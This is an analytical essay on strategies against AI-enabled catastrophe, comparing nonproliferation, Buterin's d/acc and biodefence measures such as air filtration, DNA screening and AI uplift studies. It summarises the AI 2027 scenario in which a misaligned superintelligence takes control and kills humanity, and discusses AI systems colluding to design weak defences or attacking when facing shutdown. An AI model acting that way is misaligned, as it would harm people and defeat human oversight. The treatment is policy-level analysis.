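In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a nonproliferation policy with a narrower purpose, which is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states while the great powers go on competing. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium, and chips could have built-in features that disable them if they are smuggled. Developers would protect their model weights from theft and train their models to refuse dangerous requests.

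This would be easier to negotiate than Plan A, since Washington and Beijing both have reasons to keep such weapons from terrorists and neither would have to give up its best AI. But it would do less to stop either government from building something it couldn't control. To prevent that, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence, in which each power threatens to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Plan A's threat against data centres is similar enough that the AI Futures Project agreed to credit their idea after Hendrycks complained.

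Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers of the worldbuilding contest, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that no one should build AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at least until people know how to control it. Developers could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of these qualities, such as a system that excels at designing drugs but can do little else. Aguirre proposes legal limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one, along with strict liability for developers of the riskiest systems.

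An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the limit on running a model equals about 100,000 of them. The secret project in *AI 2040* has five times as many. In Aguirre's world, a government with that hidden stock could run a system well beyond the legal limit, and no legal AI would be powerful enough to match it. Plan A, by contrast, gives honest countries stronger AI to defend themselves with, but it also creates much more for a cheat or a rogue AI to seize. Aguirre's world would be safer if very few chips stayed hidden, and people would get many of the same cures, perhaps later. But governments would have to keep lowering the limits as algorithms improved.

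### Copies, ideas and borrowed time

American export controls show how AI capabilities can spread even when chip sales are restricted. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, calls the controls on chip sales to China "incredibly successful", but it also says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones through talent, loopholes and distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one, so a company that sells access to its model also supplies the answers needed to make a partial copy.

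Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) against trying to keep dangerous capabilities from ever spreading. Because the cost of matching a leading developer keeps falling, a government that tried this would have to control smaller and smaller amounts of computing power, and would end up policing ordinary people's computers. Toner thinks governments should treat the time before a capability spreads, which Pilz and colleagues also wanted to use, as an "adaptation buffer" to prepare society for many people having it.

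Plan A also treats restriction as only a way to buy time, but it would use that time mainly to solve alignment before the controls fail, whereas Toner would use it to make society less vulnerable to misuse. A government could fund both. If it funded neither, the restrictions would only postpone the damage.

Toner's approach depends on society adapting in time, which may not be possible for some dangers. The worst case would be one of Nielsen's "dominant" recipes for ruin, which no defence could stop. A few more years would then help only if governments used them to keep anyone from finding the recipe, or to keep some essential material away from attackers permanently. Such a material might stay scarce for a long time, as plutonium has for eighty years, but one person could quickly copy a list of instructions for everyone else.

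## Worlds where defence beats attack

Once anyone can copy a dangerous capability, people will be safe only if most attacks fail or do little harm. Some hopeful authors think this is achievable because they assume AI will help people who develop vaccines, repair software and protect buildings at least as much as it helps attackers. A free world with many governments, companies and AI systems could then stay safe without anyone watching every home. AI clearly helps both sides. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Shifts the Offense-Defense Balance in Biosecurity*, the policy specialist Paul-Enguerrand Fady discusses how AI speeds up work on vaccines and diagnostic tests but also makes misuse easier.

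The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Defensive dominance is a state of technology in which protection is reliably cheaper or more effective than attack. A world can be fairly safe without it, because far more people want protection than want to destroy a city. Suppose each of the 8,000 potential attackers in the earlier calculation spends $100,000 a year, and it takes $1,000 of protection to cancel out each dollar. Protection would then cost $800 billion a year, less than Bostrom's freedom tags. But if it took $100,000 to cancel out each dollar, protection would cost $80 trillion a year, most of what the world now produces, and some weapons might be impossible to defend against at any price.

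The balance depends partly on which inventions come first. Bostrom calls trying to influence this order "differential technological development". It means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that counter dangers from other inventions. For example, a government could fund vaccine research but not work that makes viruses deadlier. Many technologies are harder to classify as dangerous or protective. A program that finds software flaws is equally useful to engineers who repair them and criminals who exploit them.

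### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has built a programme called d/acc around this idea. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He proposed it in 2023 and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to speed up technologies that protect them without giving more power to a central authority. Examples include air filters, open-source vaccines, secure computer hardware and tools that help readers judge what is true.

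Buterin thinks safety and freedom support each other. He argues that small communities can govern themselves where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. He expects places where attack is easy to face a constant risk of catastrophe, or a ruler who offers protection and then stays in power permanently. He also sees central authorities as a source of danger. He says governments funded research that may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

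He illustrates the programme with a scene set in 2042, when scientists have just sequenced a new virus. The last two potential pandemics ended early because people monitoring wastewater and social media noticed them. Many people carry pocket air testers, which can recognise the new virus from a single breath after downloading an update. Instructions for making a vaccine at any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Most people carry on as usual and rely on filtered air, while someone with an immune condition lets an AI assistant on their own device choose the safest restaurants. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Two months later, a disease that might have been five times worse than COVID-19 has disappeared.

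This scene explains much more than most hopeful depictions do, because it shows what protects people and how much cooperation that requires. The numbers are also plausible. If the 60% infected nobody and everyone else behaved normally, each case would cause 40% as many new infections as before. The outbreak would then shrink as long as the filters had already kept new infections below 2.5 per case. But Buterin chose a fairly convenient virus, which scientists identify while there are still few cases. An attacker might release several viruses in many cities at once.

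The scene covers the other dangers in less detail. Cryptography keeps the health data private, but nobody attacks the air testers or the power supply, and there is no rogue AI. Elsewhere in the essay, Buterin says he wants developers to build tools instead of highly autonomous agents, and then to connect people and computers ever more closely until superintelligence is a combination of the two. That might prevent machines from acting without people, but it would also give superhuman abilities to any member of the apocalyptic residual who took part.

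Buterin is still interested in systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act, which he and his hosts discuss as "sanctuary technology" in the podcast *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026).

### Paying for protection and buying time

Clean air in a railway station protects passengers who paid nothing towards it, so companies have little reason to provide enough of it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that Buterin had left open how markets would have to change to pay for defence. Buterin has since suggested several answers, including "deep funding", in which jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to some goal. AI models extend the jurors' judgements to thousands of other projects, and the models that agree best with the jurors determine how the money is divided.

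Another suggestion is to make people legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe. If an AI broke into a company's DNA-making machine to produce a pathogen, victims could sue the company. Owners of laboratories and computers everywhere would then have a reason to secure them. However, no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions, so liability would be weakest as an incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Buterin also concedes that liability would not restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

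The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defences, so governments also have to slow the dangerous technology. His fallback is a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all signed a new authorisation each week. The same signatures would keep every chip running, so no one could exempt a favoured user.

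This is a large exception for someone who distrusts central authorities. Any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Buterin regards the arrangement as a stopgap because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, so the defences would have to be ready by then.

### Two worlds in 2035

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes a d/acc world and an alternative called Tool AI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios after interviewing specialists, including Buterin for d/acc and Anthony Aguirre for Tool AI. They present both worlds as plausible if certain conditions hold, and don't recommend either. The institute also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in each scenario, so readers can follow whether the real world is moving towards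 either one.

In the Tool AI world, people use powerful systems that are often narrow and have little ability to act on their own. The scenario explores whether these systems could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI, so it is more an alternative to a post-AGI world than an example of one. The design deals most directly with rogue AI, since a system that only answers questions about proteins is unlikely to escape and seize power. It does less to prevent misuse. A tool for designing medicines might also help someone design a pathogen, and a tool that finds flaws in software would be just as useful to a thief. People could also connect several tools to make a more autonomous system.

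The d/acc world has the opposite strengths. It relies on cooperation between many groups, technology that protects privacy, and systems that keep working after something goes wrong. Such systems should limit the damage from pathogens and cyberattacks, whoever launches them, and a stolen model matters less if everyone else has comparable AI and good protection. But having many independent developers makes it more likely that one of them will release a rogue AI. Neither design offers much protection against an entirely new kind of weapon, though a society with stored food and spare equipment would probably recover better from one.

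### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, has two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading American company, OpenBrain, presses on because the United States is determined to beat China. OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved alignment. A superintelligence called Consensus-1 eventually gains control and covers large areas with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that infect almost everyone without causing alarm. A chemical spray then triggers them, most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

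In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pauses at a critical moment so researchers can make the AI's reasoning understandable to people. American AI companies merge, the superintelligence turns out to be aligned, and people survive and enjoy enormous wealth. But a small group controls the AI that everyone's safety depends on.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin mainly objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. By 2029, even in the scenario's race ending, medicine has cured cancer and ageing, and people can upload their minds. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He estimates that such measures, with quick testing and stronger immune systems, could cut the spread of airborne disease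 by a factor of 10 to 20. He also expects AI to make critical software very hard to break into.

Buterin does not expect people to win a war against a powerful AI easily. He argues that the AI would have a lot to lose, so it might not attack if there were a good chance of partial failure. That risk could deter an AI that wanted to keep its position, but not someone who wanted to destroy civilisation no matter what they lost. An AI that expected people to shut it down might also decide to take the risk.

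His argument depends on three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, control physical security, including protection against pathogens and drones, and the leading AI does not control them all.
2. The leading AI cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
3. It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way, since governments might develop their own systems or all depend on one contractor. For the third, he proposes a more fragmented internet and personal AI systems that are loyal to their users and warn them about manipulation. Politicians, officials and programmers would need these systems most urgently because their decisions affect everyone's defences.

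Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the race ending nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the loyal assistants would not exist. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that AI systems would also have to design the defences. If the best systems were all working together against people, they could design poor defences or none. More companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Decentralisation protects people only if the centres can fail independently, and a hundred cities that depend on copies of the same faulty AI could all fail at once.

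Buterin also wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting every wolf. Kokotajlo agrees that this is better when there is a choice, but says there often isn't one. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He would decide case by case, and for superintelligence he thinks the best strategy is to ensure that the most powerful systems at any time are aligned.

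The comparison with murder is fair, except that the threat of prison deters many would-be murderers but not the apocalyptic residual. The police would have to catch those attackers beforehand, which raises the problems of surveillance again.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, said in the discussion that he had not yet read Buterin's essay but doubted that people would build defences in time. If defensive AI naturally stayed ahead, he asked, where was the AI that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged? He added that even COVID-19 had not led governments to stop risky virus research or invest heavily in preventing the next pandemic. The history of fire safety, Nielsen's favourite example, partly supports him. Societies eventually protected themselves very well, but many fire codes followed deadly fires. Societies can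 learn this way only if they survive the first disaster in good enough shape to prevent the second.

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned should not be the only plan, and that a later arrival of superintelligence would leave more room for defence. He also admits that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. They disagree largely about how far ahead the leading AI would be. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, running to about 2035, and predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who built the protective tools before the leading AI could interfere.

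Buterin has doubts about whether a balance between many AI systems would last. He told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, their relative power stays the same, but if growth is faster than that, a small lead widens. Suppose each system's rate of improvement is proportional to the square of its capability, and one starts 10% ahead of another. By the time the follower's capability has grown tenfold, the leader is 11 times as capable as the follower. An author who wants many centres of power has to assume growth no faster than exponential, or explain what keeps the lead from widening.

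### What happens when both sides try harder

AI could affect the balance between attack and defence just by letting both sides do more of what they already do. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe treated the chance of a successful attack as a function of how much each side invests, and asked what happens when both invest more. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment helped attackers at first but helped defenders once both sides were investing enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

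Suppose a system has ten hidden weak points. Each side has the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them, and all the searches are independent. Defenders repair every weak point they find, so attackers can use one only if they find it and the defenders miss it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that attackers have at least one way in is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given weak point | Chance that attackers have a way in |
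|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

When neither attackers nor defenders search much for weak points, attackers seldom find any. As both get better at searching, attackers find more weak points than defenders have repaired. Eventually defenders find nearly all of them, and little is left to attack. A world with superintelligence might be near this last stage, which would support optimistic depictions. But people would first have to survive the middle stage, when attackers have the advantage, and a depiction that opens in a safe 2045 can leave out those most dangerous years.

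The result also depends on both sides making the same effort. If attackers found each weak point 99% of the time but defenders, using older tools, found only half, attackers would have a way in 99.9% of the time. The example further assumes that defenders can repair what they find and that nobody adds new weak points. These assumptions may be reasonable for a small, carefully maintained program, but they are less reasonable for the human body, because a scientist who discovers a weakness in the immune system can't quickly fix it in eight billion people.

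### The historical record

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, argued in 2023 that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes much, even when technology changes rapidly. Biology, for example, has advanced greatly without any noticeable increase in the frequency or damage of biological attacks. If this pattern continues, there is some reason to doubt claims that AI will suddenly favour attackers or suddenly make everyone safe.

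Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are usually defenders too. An invading army has to hold the territory it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. So a technology that makes attack easier also makes it harder for attackers to keep what they gain.

This makes sense for states and criminals, but not for the people Bostrom worries about most. A cult that wants to end civilisation has no conquered territory to defend, and a person who releases a virus may not expect to survive it. The historical record is therefore better evidence about wars and theft than about attempts at mass murder, which have been rare and often incompetent. The past balance could also have been stable because attackers needed skills that were hard to learn, and AI might make those skills easy to learn.

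### Strong in one place, weak in another

Even if the overall balance shifted far towards defence, people could still be in danger if one kind of attack remained easy. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin said that an attacker's advantage in one domain is not a failure in itself. In ordinary conflicts, strength elsewhere can compensate, so a country with a weak navy may still be safe if it has a strong army and good allies.

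The objection is that strong defences against some catastrophic dangers don't make up for a weak defence against another. Secure software doesn't help someone who has caught an engineered virus, and an attacker can choose whichever method works best. Suppose the world has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a catastrophe from each of three dangers in a given year, and a 95% chance for a fourth. If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all four is about 94.7%. Eliminating the first three would raise it only to 95%.

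When an attack needs several steps, a strong defence at one step can make up for a weak one at another. A rogue AI might have to break into a laboratory's computers, persuade an employee to help and then spread a pathogen. Good security at any one of these steps could stop it. An attacker who already works in the laboratory needs fewer steps, so fewer defences apply.

### Months and years

Defences are useful only if they arrive before attackers can use the capability they protect against. The best models that anyone can download are now only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Open-weight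 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Half a year can be enough to repair a lot of software, since a company can send an update to millions of computers in a day, but it is very little time to change buildings. In the discussion of *AI 2027*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson expected broad physical infrastructure to take several years to roll out. If builders could fit good air filters in 5% of buildings a year, they would cover only about 3% in seven months and need 16 years to reach 80%. To reach 80% in seven months, they would have to work about 27 times as fast.

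Robots might eventually make that possible, but someone has to build the robots and the filter factories first. Davidson's point also applies to an AI trying to take over the world, which would need its own machines and energy to replace human workers. He therefore thought that defenders six months behind could still cope. But a person who only wanted to start a pandemic would not need to build up industry first.

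Defenders can have more time than the lag between models gives them. Governments can begin fitting filters before any AI can design a dangerous pathogen, and developers can give defenders early access to a new model. But this requires people to pay for protection against something that has not happened yet, and Yudkowsky doubts they will. When Axios asked AI leaders which risk worried them most, almost all named a pathogen that would emerge before governments and companies had perfected ways to detect and prevent it, and would spread too quietly, widely and quickly to stop.

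## Defence against engineered pathogens

Buterin thinks people could make buildings and bodies so resistant to airborne disease that even an engineered virus could not spread easily. His case depends on the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. An outbreak grows while that average is above 1, but if protective measures bring it below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

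*My response to AI 2027* gives rough figures for three measures. Cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine of infected people by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, near the top of the 10- to 20-fold reduction the piece claims overall. It says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

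Measles is a hard test, since epidemiologists commonly put its R0 at 12 to 18:

| Protection | Reproduction number if R0 is 12 | Reproduction number if R0 is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 |
| 10-fold reduction | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18-fold reduction | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20-fold reduction | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 18-fold reduction, but only for half of transmission | 6.3 | 9.5 |

Buterin's claim about measles therefore holds only near the top of his range. At the bottom, measles would still spread, though far more slowly. If the reproduction number were 1.2, one case would lead to about 6 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If it were 1.8, one case would lead to about 360.

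The last row of the table matters most, because people also infect each other in places that no public programme reaches, such as at home. If a share *c* of transmission happens where the measures apply, and they reduce it by a factor *k*, the reproduction number becomes R0 × (1 − *c* + *c*/*k*). For an R0 of 12 and an 18-fold reduction, *c* has to exceed 97% before the outbreak shrinks. Even measures that blocked all transmission where they apply would have to cover 92% of transmission. For a virus with an R0 of 3, the same 18-fold reduction would only have to cover 71%.

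Multiplying the three figures also assumes that the measures don't overlap. Someone who tests positive and stays at home is no longer in an office with filtered air, and may infect their family in an unfiltered flat. The office filters then add less than the fourfold reduction they might have achieved alone.

### Cleaner air in real buildings

Filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill germs very well in laboratories, but researchers have found much weaker effects in occupied buildings. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* describes a trial, published in July 2026, that covered 91 English care homes and 1,158 residents. The researchers randomly chose 47 homes to receive high-efficiency filters for one winter, in communal areas and up to 16 bedrooms. Residents of those homes caught as many respiratory infections as residents of the other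 homes.

The team did not measure air quality, so it could not tell whether the filters had failed to clean the air or residents had caught infections in other ways, such as from contaminated surfaces. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen of Harvard objected that it was unclear how often the filters ran. The Bristol team reported that homes followed the instructions well, but no research staff visited to check.

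Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested ultraviolet lamps in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care homes. They switched the lamps on in one part of each home and off in another for six weeks, then swapped. They counted 248 infections with the lamps off and 227 with them on. The infection rate was about 9% lower with the lamps on, a difference chance could easily explain. However, a later analysis of the whole period found 12.2% fewer infections a week with the lamps on.

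At the most favourable end of their margin of error, the reduction was 23%, whereas Buterin's factor of 4 means 75%. If cleaner air cut transmission by only 9%, his 18-fold reduction would shrink to about fivefold, and measles would have a reproduction number of 2.4 to 3.6. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because the lamps did not cover bedrooms, and staff and visitors could bring in infections. A city that cleaned the air everywhere might do much better, but nobody has shown a fourfold reduction across a city.

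The most promising results come from far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a shorter wavelength than conventional germicidal lamps emit. Within legal exposure limits it appears safe for skin and eyes, so the lamps can shine directly into occupied rooms. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 Danish care homes over six months. In the home with lamps in its common rooms, the rate of infections treated in hospital was 88% lower than in the ten homes without lamps, after adjustment for age. In the home that also had lamps in bedrooms, the rate was only 31% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance.

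It would be odd for more lamps to do less good. The researchers did not assign the homes at random, and the home with the better result cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other cleaned them weekly. They also counted urinary infections, which cleaner air would be unlikely to prevent. The paper lists the lamps' manufacturer among its author affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

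*Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French team's stricter test of conventional ultraviolet. The team installed 848 devices in 12 nursing homes and hid light-blocking filters in some of them, so neither residents nor staff could tell which ones worked. The trial was due to finish in April 2026.

### Early warning

To cut transmission by Buterin's factor of 3, infected people must avoid two-thirds of the infections they would otherwise cause. If 80% of them quarantined perfectly once warned and the rest ignored the warning, it would have to reach those who cooperated before they had caused about 17% of the infections they would otherwise cause. In his story set in 2042, about 60% cooperate. Even an instant warning would then cut transmission by a factor of only 2.5, and the whole stack of defences would cut it by a factor of 15. Each case of measles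 would then cause between 0.8 and 1.2 new infections on average.

Current tests are a long way from this. In the winter of 2024–25, researchers randomly chose some of 20 Toronto nursing homes to receive a machine for testing residents on site. CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* reports that results came back sooner. But staff using such a machine still have to notice symptoms promptly, and some diseases spread before symptoms appear.

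Someone also has to discover a new virus before anyone can test for it. As Buterin points out, a PCR test can't do this, because it copies only genetic sequences that its designers already know. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or air, so it can detect an unfamiliar virus. Recognising that the virus is dangerous is harder, because sewage is full of harmless microbes that nobody has catalogued. Analysts can partly overcome this by looking for any sequence that keeps becoming more common.

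Suppose infections double every three days in a city of ten million, and monitors raise the alarm when 10,000 people have caught the virus. If nothing slowed the spread, half the city would have caught it after nine more doublings, or 27 days. The city could hand out masks and close schools in that time, but it could not install filters in every building.

### Vaccines and masks

Regulators authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine nearly eleven months after scientists published the virus's sequence. Some vaccines were designed within days, so most of that time went on testing and manufacturing. AI that only sped up design would therefore save little time. An author who promises a vaccine within weeks, as Buterin does, has to explain how people would know it was safe and who would make billions of doses.

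The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the wait for a vaccine to 100 days. If infections doubled every three days, there would be 33 doublings in that time, more than enough to infect everybody. If other measures slowed the doubling time to three weeks, infections would grow only about 27-fold. Clean air and early warning could therefore save a great many lives even if they never brought the reproduction number below 1.

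Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have a strong advantage in biology because cures take a long time to develop, a pathogen multiplies in the meantime, and many viruses still have no cure. This is a good argument against relying on medicines, but a weaker one against relying on filters and masks, which work without anyone identifying the pathogen first.

Governments can also buy masks in advance. A well-fitted N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of fine test particles, and a reusable model could protect workers who supply water, food and electricity. But people have to take masks off to eat, and few would wear one in bed beside an infected partner. Masks therefore help least at home, where people also lack the protection of filters in public buildings.

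### Checking orders for DNA

The measures described so far limit an outbreak that has already begun. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop some attackers before that point. Scientists order DNA from companies that make it to specification, and software compares each order with lists of sequences from known toxins and pathogens. If it finds a match, the company can investigate the customer.

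*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could defeat this software. A protein can sometimes keep its function even if a designer changes much of its sequence. The researchers used freely available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, and the screening software could not reliably recognise the new versions. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they then worked confidentially with DNA companies and software makers to repair the programs before publishing.

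The repairs greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work. The defenders succeeded, but only because well-intentioned people found the flaw first. The researchers had also started from proteins already known to be dangerous. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said it is harder to predict whether an entirely new protein would be harmful. An author who assumes that superintelligence designs new proteins must also assume that someone has solved this problem.

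Attackers can also avoid screening by ordering from a company that doesn't do it. According to ARI (2026), American law in January 2026 did not require DNA companies to screen orders for hazardous sequences. Testers had found that several companies would send fragments of regulated viruses to home addresses without asking questions. Even if companies with 95% of the market screened perfectly, an attacker who knew about the others would order from them.

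In early 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, which would make DNA screening compulsory. The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader system. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the bill and noted that many leading firms already met its standards. In *Anthropic report*, published in September, Gounder (2026) still pointed to gaps in DNA screening and in the rules for risky research.

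Even a worldwide law would not stop a government that made its own DNA. According to the policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may block someone working alone, but other countries mostly have to deter a state programme.

### How much AI helps an attacker

AI models already match or beat specialists on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices using language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices who had only the internet. The novices using models also beat experts on three of the four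 tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone, so the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

Laboratory work has proved harder. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt a series of tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They let 77 participants, chosen at random, use the leading models of the time with safety classifiers switched off, and restricted the other 76 to ordinary internet sources. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

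With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Combining results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People using AI also got further through most of the steps, but both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Many readers took the result as evidence that biology depends on practical skills that text can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice from the models was also to blame. At one stage, 56 people in the AI group seemed to be on the right track, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But only 29 of the 56 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%.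 Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the others.

This makes the trial much less reassuring about current models, and it provides very little evidence about superintelligence. The low success rate is not very reassuring either. Nine of the 153 participants finished, about 6%, and the same share of the 8,000 potential attackers in the earlier calculation would be about 470 people. Making a pandemic pathogen would be far harder than the exercise, and most attackers would not have a laboratory provided for them. But a method that fails 94% of the time can still be very dangerous when one success could kill millions.

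In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a future trial instead found a fivefold benefit from AI. They evidently expected other requirements to keep limiting the risk, such as obtaining materials and wanting to cause a pandemic.

In 2025, some AI companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July with its ChatGPT agent, which it classed as highly capable in biology. Such ratings are hard to turn into a probability. Turner (2026) examines how far the tests behind these ratings are from an estimate of real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

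Trained people may be a greater worry than novices. Gounder describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that raised concerns about biological weapons. Trained people already have many of the practical skills that the novices in the trial lacked, so better advice could help them more.

### What filters and quarantine would miss

Buterin excludes mirror life from his argument. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and living things almost always use the same one. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might miss it because they recognise molecules largely by shape. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might also be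 unable to attack it.

If such a bacterium could live in soil and infect plants and animals, people could catch it without meeting an infected person, and R0 would be a poor measure of the danger. Filters and ultraviolet light should still work against it indoors, since neither depends on which way round its molecules are. But the enzymes in ordinary sequencing machines can't read mirror DNA, so a system that monitored sewage for new pathogens could miss it.

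Buterin finds it easier to see how people could defend themselves against mirror life than against a virus that spreads silently. This seems too hopeful, because nobody can filter the air in a forest or vaccinate every wild plant. The best protection at present is that mirror bacteria would be extremely difficult to make. An author who gives every laboratory a superintelligent assistant removes much of that difficulty, and so needs some lasting way to stop anyone from making the bacteria.

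Some biological weapons are not contagious. Anthrax hardly ever passes between people, so its reproduction number is close to zero even without countermeasures, yet a large release could still kill many people. Quarantine would be pointless, but filters would help people indoors, and quick treatment could save many of those who had breathed it in. The damage would depend on how much the attacker released, which makes such weapons less suitable for killing billions.

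Plant diseases can travel on the wind or on insects, and crops can't isolate as people can. Growing many varieties would stop one disease from destroying everything, and stored food would give farmers time to replant. Buterin's measures include neither crop diversity nor food storage.

A slow-acting infection could spread for years before anybody fell ill. HIV circulated for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, and air filters would not have slowed it because it isn't airborne. Sequencing is the measure most likely to catch such an infection, if someone samples the right places and takes an unexplained virus seriously when nobody is sick.

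The largest gap in protection, by number of people, is in poor countries. If a fifth of the world's people had no protection, 1.6 billion people would face a disease as infectious as measles spreading at full speed. Rich countries with a reproduction number of 0.67 would be fairly safe even if travellers kept bringing the disease in, since each imported case would lead to a cluster of about three cases, including the traveller. If the disease killed three-quarters of the unprotected population, it would still cause 1.2 billion deaths, enough to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, while life in the protected countries could look almost normal.

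### What an author would have to show

An author who wants readers to believe in a world safe from engineered disease should say where people are still likely to infect each other. Clean air in schools and offices is a good start, but the 97% calculation shows that safety also depends heavily on homes, buses and crowded clinics. The author could put filters in those places, or give people vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses. For a pathogen much like measles, almost everyone would need filtered air or a vaccine.

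The author also has to explain who paid for all this before the first attack, and how the protections reached countries that couldn't afford them. If people can print DNA at home, the printers need checks that their owners can't remove. A world that also has mirror biology needs permanent control of the laboratories that could make mirror organisms, as well as defences.

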